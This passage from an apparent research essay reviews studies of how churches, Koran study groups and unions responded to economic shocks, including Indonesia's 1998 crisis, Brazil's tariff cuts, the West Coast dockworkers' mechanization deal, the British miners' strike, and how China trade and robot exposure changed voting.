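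Chen's explanation adds insurance to the club model. Members decide how much of their income to give after they know how the crisis has affected them, and the group divides the money according to how devoted each member appears. Suppose a rice farmer earns $100 a month and gives 5% of it, while a teacher whose salary has fallen earns $40 and gives 10%. The pool holds $9. The teacher gave twice as large a share of income, so the teacher receives $6 and the farmer $3, a net transfer of $2 from the farmer to the teacher.

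The farmer would do better to leave, but Chen thinks social pressure keeps such people in. Villagers said in interviews that they attended to avoid being shamed by their neighbors. Members of savings clubs, who take turns receiving the pot, face much less of this pressure, and distress did not lead people to join those clubs. Despite the pressure, wetland owners cut back on Koran study during the crisis, so the groups were losing some of the people best able to pay.

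Chen has no records of money passing between households, so the evidence that religious groups provided insurance is indirect. Among households that increased their Koran study, the chance of needing alms or credit for daily necessities fell by 50% over the next three months. It fell by 24% among those whose study stayed the same and by 5% among those who took no part. Families who could manage extra meetings may already have been recovering. Interviewees also described a Koran group that announced job openings and matched members with employers, and an Islamic school that offered scholarships to children whose parents could no longer pay public school fees.

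Spare time doesn't explain the rise in Koran study, because hard-hit households worked longer hours and took up no other social activity. Grief doesn't seem to explain it either, since deaths in the family didn't lead to more Koran study.

Still, banks don't open in villages at random. When Chen controlled for the number of shops and whether a place was urban, the estimate stayed the same size but became less precise. Knowing it can borrow may also calm a family's fears, so the family may feel less need to pray. The credit result is therefore good evidence that insurance was part of the attraction, but much weaker evidence against comfort being part of it too. Participation also kept rising, from 61% of households in August 1998 to 71% a year later, while the economy was partly recovering. Chen suggests that the crisis had taught people to expect more shocks. Some people may also have joined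 for help and stayed because they liked the company or had come to believe.

The published article, *Club Goods and Group Identity* (Chen, 2010), keeps these conclusions and adds that religious institutions steadied spending most among people who had been less religious before the crisis. In *Lessons from the Indonesian financial crisis of 1998*, Rees (2010) takes the credit result to mean that state and religious institutions compete directly. That slightly overstates the result, because not every lender in the study was part of the state, though a government could presumably offer the same protection if it wanted to.

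Indonesian villages had rice farmers who could still contribute, but a congregation whose members had nearly all worked at the same closed plant would have few, if any, people who could.

### Floods, farm debts and frustrated graduates

Americans have reacted similarly to sudden losses. *Religiosity and Financial Crises in the United States* (Orman, 2019) examines the farm crisis of the 1980s, which devastated agricultural regions but barely touched the cities. Religious attendance rose in the affected areas among people who worked in agriculture. After the housing crash of 2007–2008, Orman found a similar rise among people in housing-related industries in the places it hit. Free time doesn't explain these increases, since people with jobs attended more than people without jobs. *Church Membership and Social Insurance* (Ager, Hansen and Lønstrup, 2016) found that church membership grew in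 counties flooded in the Great Mississippi Flood of 1927.

Egypt's Islamic revival, which began in the 1970s, fits the insurance story less well. *A Theory of the Islamic Revival* (Carvalho, 2009) traces such revivals to envy and unfulfilled aspirations, as growth raises people's hopes and then their chances of moving up disappear. *Education, Social Mobility and Religious Movements* (Binzel and Carvalho, 2017) later showed that social mobility had declined among educated young Egyptians. *Why did the Muslim Brotherhood take off in the 1970s?*, a blog post that surveys this research, describes how frustrated graduates found solace in religion and how the Brotherhood attracted followers with social services and a sense of righteous purpose.

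A loan could replace what a farmer lost in a flood, but it would do little for the disappointment of a graduate who expected an office job and ended up driving a taxi. That graduate may have lost no income. Automation could put many graduates in this position without any layoffs, because firms would stop hiring them.

### More prayer and more fighting?

Koran study is an ordinary part of Muslim life, and more of it doesn't mean more extremism. Study groups range from liberal to radical, and the village survey doesn't record which kind people joined. Determining whether the religious upsurge affected unrest requires data on violence.

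Chen (2007), in *Islamic resurgence and social violence during the Indonesian financial crisis*, compared measures of religious activity with social violence from 1990 to 2001. Religious intensity and violence were more strongly associated in regions with more economic distress, and less strongly where people had other forms of insurance. This is close to the evidence needed to show that religious groups amplified unrest. Chen also reports that Koran study, places of worship and religious schools together account statistically for almost all of the violence during the crisis.

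But the crisis also brought down Suharto's dictatorship, and clashes between communities multiplied afterwards. Where order had broken down most, people might have both prayed more and fought more without one causing the other.

De Juan, Pierskalla and Vüllers (2015), in *The pacifying effects of local religious institutions*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about the same country. They used a 2003 census of more than 60,000 villages, about 7% of which had seen mass fighting in the previous year. The predicted chance of fighting was about 30% in villages with the fewest places of worship per person and only 1–2% in those with the most, though most villages fall between these extremes. When they compared only villages in the same district, the coefficient for places of worship per person shrank to about a fifth of its size but remained statistically significant.

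Their explanation is that local religious leaders hear about quarrels early and have the standing to settle them. In the village of Bok in 2008, for example, religious leaders visited people involved in tense demonstrations, reminded them of their duty to avoid violence and got the two sides to negotiate without formal police intervention. The census offers some support, since villages where fighting broke out were more likely to end it peacefully if they had more places of worship.

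However, De Juan and colleagues found no significant effect on violence in which religious actors took part. During the fighting between Christians and Muslims in Sulawesi, churches and mosques served as military headquarters. This exception matters because ethnic and religious clashes caused nearly 90% of the deaths in one data set covering 14 provinces from 1990 to 2003, although they made up only 17% of violent incidents. Places of worship may have prevented many village brawls without affecting most of the killing.

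The two sets of results might both be right. Chen's measures include religious activity, which changed quickly during the crisis, while De Juan and colleagues count places of worship, many of which had presumably stood for years under leaders everyone knew. A long-established mosque could be better at settling quarrels than a group full of frightened newcomers, but neither study tests that idea. De Juan and colleagues also don't test whether places of worship changed the effect of an economic shock, so their results don't show whether religion was a buffer.

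### Tariff cuts and Pentecostal churches in Brazil

Indonesia's crisis was over fairly quickly, and the survey ended in 1999. Researchers can follow the effects of Brazil's trade reform for longer. The federal government cut tariffs in the early 1990s, and the most protected industries lost the most. Regions that depended on those industries suffered, while others were barely affected.

Costa, Marcantonio and Rocha (2023) found in *Stop Suffering! Economic Downturns and Pentecostal Upsurge* that the regions of Brazil more exposed to economic distress saw a persistent rise in Pentecostal affiliation. Pentecostalism is a branch of evangelical Christianity that emphasizes faith healing, speaking in tongues and the authority of the Bible. Pentecostal churches expect more of their members than most Brazilian Catholics are used to, including frequent attendance and daily Bible reading.

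*Stop Suffering*, an early draft by Costa, Marcantonio and Rocha (2017), bases the comparison on a shift-share design, which combines each region's mix of jobs with the tariff cuts in each industry. The average region faced a cut of about 3.2%, and the hardest hit faced one of 14.5%. The draft compares regions in the same state with manufacturing sectors of similar size, so it isn't just comparing factory towns with farming ones. The later tariff cuts also don't predict how a region's earnings changed in the 1980s, which suggests that the hard-hit regions weren't already in decline.

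Most of the movement was between churches. *Stop suffering! Economic downturns and pentecostal upsurge* (2018), a later draft, reports that other Christian denominations lost adherents in the same regions, and that the conversions lasted through the following decade. The 2017 draft found no change in the share of people who had a religion. It also found no increase in the number of Pentecostal preachers per person, so the churches don't seem to have simply sent more pastors to poor areas.

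Between 1980 and 2000, the Pentecostal share of working-age Brazilians tripled, from 2.8% to 8.4%. The share rose throughout the country, and the tariff cuts account for differences between regions, which were much smaller than the national rise.

According to *Why did the Muslim Brotherhood take off in the 1970s?*, downturns did not increase Pentecostalism in the parts of Brazil with better social protection. That would fit the Indonesian result on credit. But Buser (2015), cited in a 2017 draft by Costa and colleagues, found that poor families in Ecuador who received government cash transfers went to more religious services than those who didn't. Perhaps a little money makes it easier to pay for the bus and give to the collection. A regular payment also differs from the option to borrow in an emergency. The Ecuador result is a reason not to assume that material relief always reduces religious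 attendance.

### "Brother votes for brother"

Brazilian Pentecostals used to say that "the believer does not meddle in politics", but by the end of the twentieth century their leaders had adopted the saying "brother votes for brother". An evangelical caucus formed in the national legislature in 1986 and grew from 4% of legislators to 15% by 2010.

The tariff cuts seem to have helped candidates connected to Pentecostal churches. In the published study, Costa and colleagues found that these candidates gained a larger share of the vote in regions with more economic distress, and that the gain lasted. Once elected, they put more emphasis on issues involving fundamental religious principles, which have little to do with tariffs or wages. If lost earnings helped to elect them, then voters' economic complaints led to more political attention to religious issues.

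Hard times could both draw people to churches and change how they vote, which makes it difficult to tell whether the churches themselves changed votes. *Brother Votes for Brother* addresses this by using a source of Pentecostal growth unrelated to recessions. From about 1960, American missionaries from the Summer Institute of Linguistics translated the Bible into Brazil's Indigenous languages. A translation takes ten years or more, and it goes faster if the missionaries have already translated the Bible into a similar language elsewhere. The paper therefore uses each language's similarity to languages outside Brazil to predict when its speakers would get a Bible. The Pentecostal share of the population rose where translations arrived.

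For each percentage point that Pentecostals gained, evangelical candidates in federal elections gained 1.3 points and far-right presidential candidates gained 0.2 points. The first figure is suspiciously large, because the gain would be only about one point even if every convert had voted for an evangelical and none had done so before. Pentecostals may have also persuaded their neighbors, or the estimate may be too high. The missionaries may also have spread conservative views among people who never converted, in which case the estimated effect of the churches wrongly includes votes that the missionaries won directly.

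The paper also examines the 2018 presidential election, which the far-right candidate Jair Bolsonaro won. A Pentecostal share ten percentage points higher meant 4.3 more points for Bolsonaro, and from this the paper attributes a fifth of his votes to Pentecostals. I'd treat this as an upper estimate, because the result comes from municipalities where people speak Indigenous languages, which hold 29% of the population, and the paper applies it to the whole country. Elsewhere, Pentecostal growth had a much weaker effect on the evangelical vote, adding about 0.3 points for each percentage point of growth.

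Candidates backed by centralized churches, such as the Universal Church of the Kingdom of God, did better among Pentecostals than candidates backed by looser networks, such as the Assemblies of God. Membership alone wasn't enough; as with the German bishops, much depended on whether leaders gave members a clear instruction. Pentecostal influence was also stronger in poorer, more rural and less educated places, where the state and other political groups were less present.

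### Did votes take the place of riots?

These studies give good support to the idea that economic shocks push people towards religion. Losing income made people more active in religion in Indonesia, and it moved Brazilians towards Pentecostal churches. It is less clear whether people generally move to stricter groups, because the Indonesian survey only shows that people took part in more religious activity, and the American studies mostly show that they attended more. These findings also don't establish that churches then turn people's anger into votes instead of riots.

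The link to votes is solid for church-connected candidates in Brazil. For the far right, it depends on combining two studies of different people. Brazilians who converted after losing earnings in the 1990s may not vote like those who converted after missionaries translated the Bible. Even if they do, an effect of 0.2 points per point is modest.

The claim about riots is a guess. None of this work on Brazil counts riots, so it can't show that hard-hit regions had fewer of them where churches were growing. The converts might never have rioted anyway. Many would probably have stayed Catholic and kept their troubles to themselves, in which case the churches added political organization without reducing disorder. Indonesia, the one country here with data on violence, fits the claim poorly, since religious activity and communal fighting both increased after the crisis.

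The guess is still plausible, because a church that meets every week, collects money and supports a candidate gives people a way to act on their anger that a crowd can't offer, and it will still be there at the next election. A test would have to compare the number of riots in regions that the tariff cuts hit equally hard, but where Pentecostal churches were stronger in some than in others for a reason unrelated to unrest. The Bible translations might provide that reason, at least in municipalities where people speak Indigenous languages.

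## Unions facing automation and plant closures

Pentecostal churches in Brazil gave converts companionship and a candidate to vote for, but they had no leverage over the employers who were cutting jobs. Unions do have leverage, but only while employers need their members' labor. In the 1950s, dockworkers on the US West Coast saw that machines would weaken their leverage, and they agreed to mechanization in exchange for compensation before most of the machines arrived.

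### The dockworkers' bargain

Longshoremen then loaded ships mostly by hand, in gangs that stowed sacks, crates and barrels piece by piece. Since a strike in 1934, their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had controlled much of how they did this work. *Automation and San Francisco Class "B" Longshoremen* (Lim, 2015) describes a custom called four-on, four-off, in which half a gang worked while the other half rested. Employers called the resting half "unnecessary men", but the custom let the gangs recover and set their own pace.

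In October 1960 the union's president, Harry Bridges, and the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association, reached the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) describes what the employers gained. They could bring in labor-saving machinery, and the minimum number of men in a ship's hold fell from eight to four. An old limit of 2,100 pounds per sling load now applied only where the work was still done as it had been in 1937. Teamsters could now load goods straight from pallet to truck, without longshoremen first unpacking and restacking them on the dock.

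In return the employers put $27.5 million into a fund over five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had promised in 1959. The fund paid for early retirement, death and disability benefits, and a guarantee of weekly pay if work ran short. Employers also promised not to lay off any fully registered man because of higher productivity, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). A man with 25 years' service could retire at 65 with $7,900 on top of his pension, or take the money in monthly installments from age 62, according to Weir's *B Men and Automation* (1967).

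The money also gave the union's officers a reason to restrain their members, because employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day of a work stoppage. The officers were already doing so before they signed the agreement. During the talks in 1960, Los Angeles dockworkers refused to work a container ship with a smaller crew, and the employers shut the port for 14 days. Lim found that the union's coast committee then warned the local's leaders that they were putting the negotiations at risk.

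The employers did very well out of the deal. By Keesling's figures, the cargo that longshoremen handled per hour rose more than fivefold between 1960 and 1977, and labor savings came to about $4.1 billion. The 1960 fund and its 1966 successor together cost $63.5 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the employers' gain, because the savings figure leaves out their spending on cranes and ships and covers six years after the second fund ended. But even a tenth of those savings would be more than six times what the funds cost.

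### The men without a vote

Members approved the agreement by 7,882 votes to 3,695. San Francisco, Bridges's home port, voted for it by six to one, while Los Angeles voted against. About 2,000 class B longshoremen, or B-men, worked on the same docks but had no vote. The union and the employers had begun recruiting them in 1958 to have extra workers during the changeover. B-men took the jobs that full members had passed over, mostly in the hold. They had to make themselves available 70% of the time whether or not there was any work, and the fund paid them nothing. Roughly 10,000 casual workers, whom employers hired by the day, ranked below them.

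The new rules affected these men first. Lim argues that employers initially raised output with almost no new machinery, by overloading slings, shrinking gangs and speeding up the work. Weir, a former B-man and not a neutral witness, cites a union bulletin according to which accidents rose by 20% in the first year, while they fell slightly on the East Coast.

In San Francisco, about 60% of the 743 B-men who started in 1959 were young Black men, many with fathers or other relatives in the union. More than a quarter of the 743 quit within three years. Others elected spokesmen to take their complaints to union meetings. In 1963 the union and the employers dismissed 82 B-men, over 80% of them Black by Weir's count, for offenses such as late dues and poor availability. Many of the 82 believed the real reason was their criticism of the agreement. They fought the dismissals for 18 years, and the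 courts ruled against them.

The docks stayed fairly calm through most of the 1960s, but that is weak evidence that the agreement prevented unrest, because the job losses people feared hadn't come yet. Shipments for the Vietnam War kept the ports busy, and longshoremen worked 26.7 million hours in 1966, up from 23.8 million in 1960. The guarantee of weekly pay cost so little that $13 million had piled up in the fund, and the union voted to share it out in bonuses of $1,200, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*.

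### The strike of 1971

The second agreement, in 1966, raised the retirement payment to $13,000 but dropped the pay guarantee, and 42% of voting members opposed it. Containers then arrived in large numbers and cut the longshore work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850, according to *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* by Waterfront Action. Hours worked along the whole coast fell by 19% in 1970. Seattle dockworkers talked every day about whether to strike, according to ILWU Local 19's *Waterfront History*.

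On July 1, 1971, about 15,000 longshoremen closed all 56 Pacific Coast ports. They struck for 134 days in two stretches, separated by an injunction that President Nixon obtained to send them back to work. *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*, a government chronicle of the dispute, presents containers as the central issue. The union's main demands included guaranteed weekly pay and the right to pack and unpack containers, work that employers often gave to members of the Teamsters, a rival union. Lim notes that by then 70% of the longshoremen belonged to the generation that had started as B-men, so the first deal had left out many of the strikers.

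The strike won rather little. The settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to full members and 18 to B-men. Before the strike began, the employers had offered full members 35 hours, according to a chronology from the Pacific Maritime Association (2025). They had also offered a first-year raise of 50 cents an hour. The union got 72 cents, but a federal board trying to hold down inflation cut this to 42. Courts then struck down a tax on containers that other workers had packed. The clearest gain went to the B-men, who had never had a guarantee before.

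Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, took a more favorable view in 1979. Air Freight News quotes his judgment that the longshoremen's setback was temporary and that they accepted the machines partly because the work got easier. The number of longshoremen, clerks and foremen fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, but limits on hiring reduced the effect on the regular workforce, and those who remained kept well-paid jobs.

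In 1955 the United Auto Workers had taken a different approach, persuading Ford to pay five cents per hour worked into a fund that topped up state unemployment benefits. Laid-off workers received about 65% of their take-home pay in total for the first four weeks and 60% for up to 22 more. While the dockworkers' fund mostly paid older men to leave, this one paid newer workers, whom companies laid off first, to wait until they were called back, which makes sense only if the job still exists. Like other mutual insurance, it could also run out of money when too many people claimed at once, as the funds at Chrysler and General Motors did in the slump of 1974–75.

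### When the mill has already closed

Dockworkers could bargain because employers still needed people to load the ships. But in September 1977, steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, learned that a New Orleans conglomerate was closing most of the Campbell Works, a local mill. Commonweal put the loss at 4,200 jobs, and The New York Review of Books put it at about 5,000.

The area's Catholic and Episcopal bishops called a meeting that same month, and more than 200 religious leaders joined what became the Ecumenical Coalition of the Mahoning Valley. With activists from the steelworkers' union, the coalition planned a company, owned by workers and residents, to buy and reopen the mill. The Architectural League's *Mahoning Valley, Ohio* describes the "Save Our Valley" accounts that supporters could open at local banks. But a steel mill cost far more than local people had saved, and the federal government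 refused to back the loans. The coalition gave up in April 1979, according to Youngstown State University. By then the mill's new owners had announced that they would close a second mill.

For a year and a half, Youngstown's churches gave people a plan to work on, and officials in Washington would listen to their bishops. Those linking ties didn't save the mill. The closures probably came closest to causing unrest in January 1980, when hundreds of steelworkers marched from their union hall and occupied US Steel's local offices for several hours after the company said it would shut its Youngstown mills too. The coalition may have helped prevent more serious unrest. But laid-off steelworkers also received supplementary benefits under their union contract and federal aid for people who had lost work to imports, and this income may explain the relative calm just as well.

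Around Pittsburgh, some 60 miles away, a network of pastors and unionists called the Denominational Ministry Strategy took a very different approach. The network began with the support of the Lutheran church. Its members accused local companies, especially Mellon Bank, of investing elsewhere while the steel towns died. They put dead fish in the bank's safe-deposit boxes and disrupted a Christmas party at a church where executives worshipped.

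D. Douglas Roth, a Lutheran minister in the steel town of Clairton, used his Sunday sermons to attack "corporate evil". About half of his 145 members asked the bishop to investigate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lutheran Officials Vote to Defrock Defiant Minister*. Roth refused the bishop's order to leave his church and spent 112 days in jail. His supporters, some with baseball bats, barricaded themselves inside for nine days. The Los Angeles Times' *Seven Seized in Barricaded Church* reported that 44 deputies surrounded the building, broke down a door and arrested seven people, who didn't resist. A church synod later voted 499 to 33 to defrock Roth, according to Time. The bishop insisted that the reason was Roth's inability to run a congregation, not his tactics.

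The pastors added a little disorder to the region. The Christian Science Monitor's *Radical ministers make waves over joblessness in Pittsburgh* reported that they had "bitterly divided" the mill towns. This division probably did more harm than the disorder, because a church in which half the members want the minister gone can't offer an unemployed steelworker much company.

Leadership seems to explain a good part of the contrast. In Youngstown, bishops led the campaign and asked for something specific that a government could have granted. In Pittsburgh, the bishop opposed the pastors, and it was less clear what a bank could do to satisfy them. But these are only two cases, and the second came after the first had failed. Anyone in Clairton who had watched the Youngstown bishops spend 19 months on a respectable plan and get nothing might well have concluded that polite methods didn't work.

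### The British miners' strike

Britain's miners had a far stronger organization than either group, and they used it before the pits closed. In March 1984 the state-owned National Coal Board announced that it would close about 20 pits and cut some 20,000 jobs. The National Union of Mineworkers, led by Arthur Scargill, called its members out on strike, and most of them stayed out for a year.

The union never held a national ballot, which gave miners who disagreed a reason to ignore the strike call, and most Nottinghamshire miners kept working. Strikers traveled there to picket the working pits, and police from all over the country came to stop them. In June 1984 thousands of pickets and police fought outside a coking plant at Orgreave, in Yorkshire. Prosecutors charged 95 people with riot and similar offenses, but the cases collapsed when the police evidence proved unreliable. Police made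 more than 11,000 arrests over the year. Two pickets died during the strike, and two strikers in South Wales killed a taxi driver by dropping a concrete block onto his car as he drove a miner to work. The strike ended in March 1985 without a settlement, and most of the pits closed over the next ten years.

By the definitions used here, the strike itself doesn't count as unrest, but the fighting does, and it's hard to imagine that much fighting without the union. Without it, miners scattered over dozens of villages would not have assembled at one coking plant on the same morning. So the union was at least partly an amplifier of unrest. But very few people died for a strike of that size and length. Oberschall's theory predicts this when both sides in a conflict are organized, and it also predicts trouble where a movement splits, as the miners did over Nottinghamshire.

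The British miners' strike of 1984–85 fits less well with the idea that rich unions are cautious. A court seized the miners' funds in October 1984, but their leaders continued the strike for another five months. One possible reason is that the miners had little to gain from a deal like the dockworkers'. The Coal Board offered severance pay, but many pits were the only large employer in their village, whereas a longshoreman who retired early with $7,900 still lived in San Francisco, where there were other employers.

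### What membership does to political views

In all these disputes the leaders' choices are on record, but the members' opinions mostly aren't. Surveys can help, but they have to account for the possibility that people who join unions already thought differently before they joined.

In *Labor Unions and White Racial Politics*, Frymer and Grumbach measured racial resentment among white Americans by combining their responses to statements such as that Black people should work their way up "without any special favors". On a scale from 0 to 100, white union members scored about five or six points lower than other white people. To test whether membership caused the difference, Frymer and Grumbach used two panel surveys covering 2010 to 2016. People who joined a union during those years became 4 to 5.5 points less resentful compared with people who hadn't joined.

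That effect is moderate and uncertain. In one of the panels, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 7 points. Panel data also can't rule out that something else changed when people joined, such as moving to a better job. But Frymer and Grumbach make a reasonable case that people don't choose their union for its views on race. Most take a job that happens to come with a union, and the steward tries to sign up everybody.

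People who left a union showed no detectable change in attitudes, which suggests that the attitudes outlast membership. That would be encouraging for a town whose plant had closed. In larger one-off surveys, though, former members differed from people who had never joined by only about half as much as current members did, so the effect may fade over a longer period.

Working alongside people of other races is also not enough to reduce racial resentment. Soldiers do that too, and Frymer and Grumbach found little sign that joining the military reduces it. They think the union's message matters, and that unions now have an interest in sending it because they need members of every race. They wouldn't expect the same effect from the segregated unions of the past. They also mention the ILWU as a union whose members make sacrifices for social justice, which is true of its history, though the 82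 dismissed B-men would have disputed that description.

Trade is a better subject for testing whether members follow their union. In *Informed Preferences*, Kim and Margalit (2017) compared American states where workers can easily opt out of a union with states where opting out is harder. If unions attracted people who already disliked imports, the gap between members and non-members should be widest where joining is a free choice. They also looked at what happened when a union changed its position on trade. In their survey of more than 4,000 workers in 12 industries, unions clearly influenced members' views, and self-selection explained only about a quarter of the effect.

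Ahlquist, Clayton and Levi (2014) studied the ILWU, which has often opposed trade agreements even though more trade means more work for dockworkers. Its members tended to share its opposition. If a union can persuade its members to go against their own financial interest, it can presumably persuade them on other matters too.

The evidence on radical-right voting is weaker. Mosimann, Rennwald and Zimmermann (2019) found in surveys from Western Europe that union members were less inclined than other voters to vote for radical-right parties. But these were one-off surveys, so the difference may arise because people drawn to such parties never join a union, or leave it in disgust.

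Selection is easier to deal with when a whole workplace decides at once. American workers vote on whether to have a union, and a workplace where 51% vote yes is much like one where 49% do, except that only the first gets a union. *Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work* (2023) uses such close votes, along with other methods, to study campaign donations between 1980 and 2016. After a union came in, workers' donations shifted towards the Democrats. Their managers' donations did too, which is more surprising because a fight over a union might be expected to push the two sides apart. However, people who donate to campaigns are unusual, and donations are weak evidence of how someone would behave after a layoff.

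Kaplan and Naidu (2024), in *Between Government and Market*, remark that political economists paid unions relatively little attention until recently, and a large gap in the research remains. These studies show fairly convincingly that unions change people's views, but most of the people studied were still at work. None of the studies compares a union member and a non-member who both lost their jobs to the same machine, which is the comparison needed to tell whether unions buffer against unrest.

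### The union hall and the gun club

A union steward's message would matter little if members never met. In *Rust Belt Union Blues* (2023), Lainey Newman and Theda Skocpol used interviews and old union newspapers to reconstruct what steelworkers' unions once did in western Pennsylvania. The union hall stood near the mill gate, and people went there for weddings, dances and a drink after the shift. Being a union man was part of a worker's identity in town. Union men usually voted Democratic too, less because of any argument than because the people they knew did.

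When the mills closed, many union halls closed too. Newman and Skocpol found that people had come to meet at gun clubs and conservative churches instead, and that workers who still belonged to a union tended to see it as a service they paid for. Electricians had kept closer ties to their union, in part because it still trained them and sent them to jobs. The dockworkers' hiring hall probably kept members close to their union in much the same way.

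The book describes persuasively how it felt to belong to a union, but it doesn't establish what changed people's votes. The closures that emptied the union halls also impoverished the towns, and national politics was moving in the same direction as the votes. People interviewed about their youth, particularly white men, may also remember the hall as friendlier than it was.

### From riot to strike?

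When workers face automation, a union clearly makes a strike more likely. It is harder to establish whether a union makes a riot less likely, because all of these disputes involved unions. We can't observe, for example, how West Coast dockworkers would have responded without the ILWU. The closest comparison is still between the English laborers who smashed threshing machines in 1830 and those who formed a union at Tolpuddle three years later.

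These cases tentatively support the view that unions change the form of a conflict more than they reduce it. In 1971 the dockworkers expressed their anger at the machines in a list of demands, and the dispute ended with a vote. That anger had been building since at least 1966, so the union's officers had delayed the conflict without resolving it. The miners' strike shows that a union can also produce fighting on a scale that unorganized people could never manage. The two disputes may have differed because the dock employers had something to offer that members would accept, up to a point, while the British government wanted the pits closed.

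Unions affect people outside their membership, mostly through politics. Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018), in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, compared neighboring counties across state borders where one state had passed a right-to-work law, which weakens unions by letting workers avoid paying for them. After such a law, the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 percentage points and turnout fell by 2 points. Fewer working-class people served in state legislatures and Congress, and state policy became more conservative. If a state with weaker unions also spends less on the unemployed, unemployed people who never belonged to a union lose support too.

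At the workplace, unions have been less generous to outsiders. Union officers answer to the members who elect them, and when work is running out they can protect those members by letting others lose work first. The dockworkers' union did this with the B-men until enough of them had become full members to demand better treatment. The casuals, who took whatever work was left after that, got no pay guarantee in 1972 either.

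## How trade and robot shocks changed politics, and whether local ties mattered

West Coast dockworkers had about ten years between their first agreement on machinery and the mass arrival of containers, and they had a union to bargain for them. Americans who made furniture, textiles or televisions had much less time after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and many had no union. Economists have since traced how competition from Chinese imports and the spread of industrial robots changed voting. Their studies cover thousands of places, so they give far better estimates of the political effects of job loss than a history of one port or coalfield can. They provide less evidence about churches, unions and clubs, because few of them measured any.

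### Comparing two regions

Nobody has a good count of the robots in each American county, so researchers apply the shift-share formula to national figures for each industry. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, also subtract the robots that an industry would have bought simply because it was growing.

Suppose American carmakers go from 20 robots per thousand workers to 35 while their output grows by 25%. Growth alone would explain five of the 15 extra robots, so the researchers count ten. Food factories go from one robot per thousand workers to two without growing, so they count one. Two regions with different industries then get these scores:

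| Region | Workers in cars | Workers in food | Exposure (robots per thousand workers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 0.10 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.05 |
| B | 1% | 15% | 0.01 × 10 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.25 |

Region A is more exposed by 0.8 robots per thousand workers. Researchers then compare how voting changed in the two regions.

Weak unions could bias this comparison. Chugunova and colleagues point out that when a state makes it harder to unionize, employers may have less reason to replace expensive workers with machines, and workers may also lose interest in politics. They therefore predict American robot use from robot adoption in five European countries, where American labor law has no influence.

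China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. *Importing Political Polarization* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2019) measures exposure to this growth by dividing the increase in Chinese imports of each product by the size of the American market for it. As in Autor's earlier work, the instrument is Chinese sales to other rich countries, here eight of them. Most of the results compare a district more exposed than three-quarters of the others with one more exposed than only a quarter.

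### The workers who stayed

Chinese competition eliminated between 1.5 and 2 million manufacturing jobs in the United States from 2000 to 2007, about a quarter of all manufacturing jobs lost in those years, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025). These losses were a small share of American employment, but they were concentrated in places that made the goods China was starting to export. By 2019, a shock one standard deviation larger had reduced the number of local manufacturing workers by about a seventh, and 36% of manufacturing workers had been exposed to a shock at least that large.

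Most workers in the exposed areas neither moved away nor switched to other kinds of work, although economists had expected them to do one or the other. Workers there became less likely to leave, entirely because more white men stayed. Most workers remained in manufacturing until they retired, with slower pay growth, while employers stopped hiring young people to replace them. That drop in young recruits accounts for 56% of the long-run decline in manufacturing employment.

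The places that lost factory jobs recovered better than the workers did. By 2013, new jobs in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants had matched the number of factory jobs lost, though about two-thirds of the overall growth in employment by 2019 was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. Younger workers, women, Hispanic Americans and immigrants took a large share of the new jobs. A former machinist could therefore feel unneeded in a town with plenty of job openings. Autor and colleagues suggest that growing old in such a fast-changing town could feed divisive politics, although their employment records don't measure how anyone felt.

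### A delayed reaction at the polls

The political reaction was slow. Autor and colleagues found little effect on which party won seats in Congress through 2008, though most of the surge in imports had happened by then. From 2010 on, harder-hit districts were about 12 percentage points more likely than lightly hit ones to elect a Republican, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 23 points.

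The Republican share of the vote hardly changed overall. Republicans seem to have gained votes in close districts, where a few points decide the seat, while Democrats gained them in safe districts. The winners were mainly conservative Republicans, and moderate Democrats lost the most. Donations also became more polarized, with left-wing donors giving about 35% more in harder-hit districts, right-wing donors giving about 23% more, and no clear change among moderates.

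In both the 2008 and 2016 presidential elections, the effect was about one percentage point in the Republican candidate's favor. The same economists calculated that if the import shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and therefore the presidency. They call this scenario restrictive because it assumes that imports affected the election only through the vote in the exposed places.

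The political response also depended on an area's racial makeup. In majority-white areas, a conservative Republican became about 15 percentage points more likely to hold the seat by 2016, although this estimate falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The evidence is much stronger for majority-nonwhite areas, where a liberal Democrat became 21.5 percentage points more likely to hold the seat, almost entirely at the expense of moderate Democrats.

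Autor and colleagues consider several reasons for the split. Job losses shrink a town's tax revenue and leave more people needing help, so groups may compete for public money. People who lose their standing at work may hold more tightly to a racial or ethnic identity, and politicians may encourage them to. The study can't separate these explanations. It also didn't record what people heard at church or in a union hall, which might have affected whom they blamed.

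The American evidence shows polarization, which could make extremism easier later. It doesn't show unrest as defined here, and voting for a conservative Republican isn't extremism. Turnout in congressional elections rose by 2.6 percentage points more in the harder-hit districts, so if anything people there became more involved in ordinary politics.

Western Europe provides more direct evidence on extremism, because voters there can choose parties well to the right of the traditional conservatives. Helen Milner's *Voting for Populism in Europe* (2021) covers 15 countries from 1990 to 2018. The average vote for what Milner calls extreme-right parties rose from 5.5% in 1990 to 10% in 2008 and later to 17%. These parties gained more in regions with larger import shocks, and after the financial crisis the center-left also lost votes in those regions. Foreign investment and, more surprisingly,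 migration had limited effects. Milner also cites separate studies of France, Germany and Italy that found a similar pattern for trade.

Milner asks why people hurt by trade didn't turn to the left, which had traditionally promised to compensate them. This may be partly because far-right parties combined opposition to globalization with a defense of traditional values, which appealed to people who felt they were losing out both economically and culturally.

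### Voting for the radical right, or not voting

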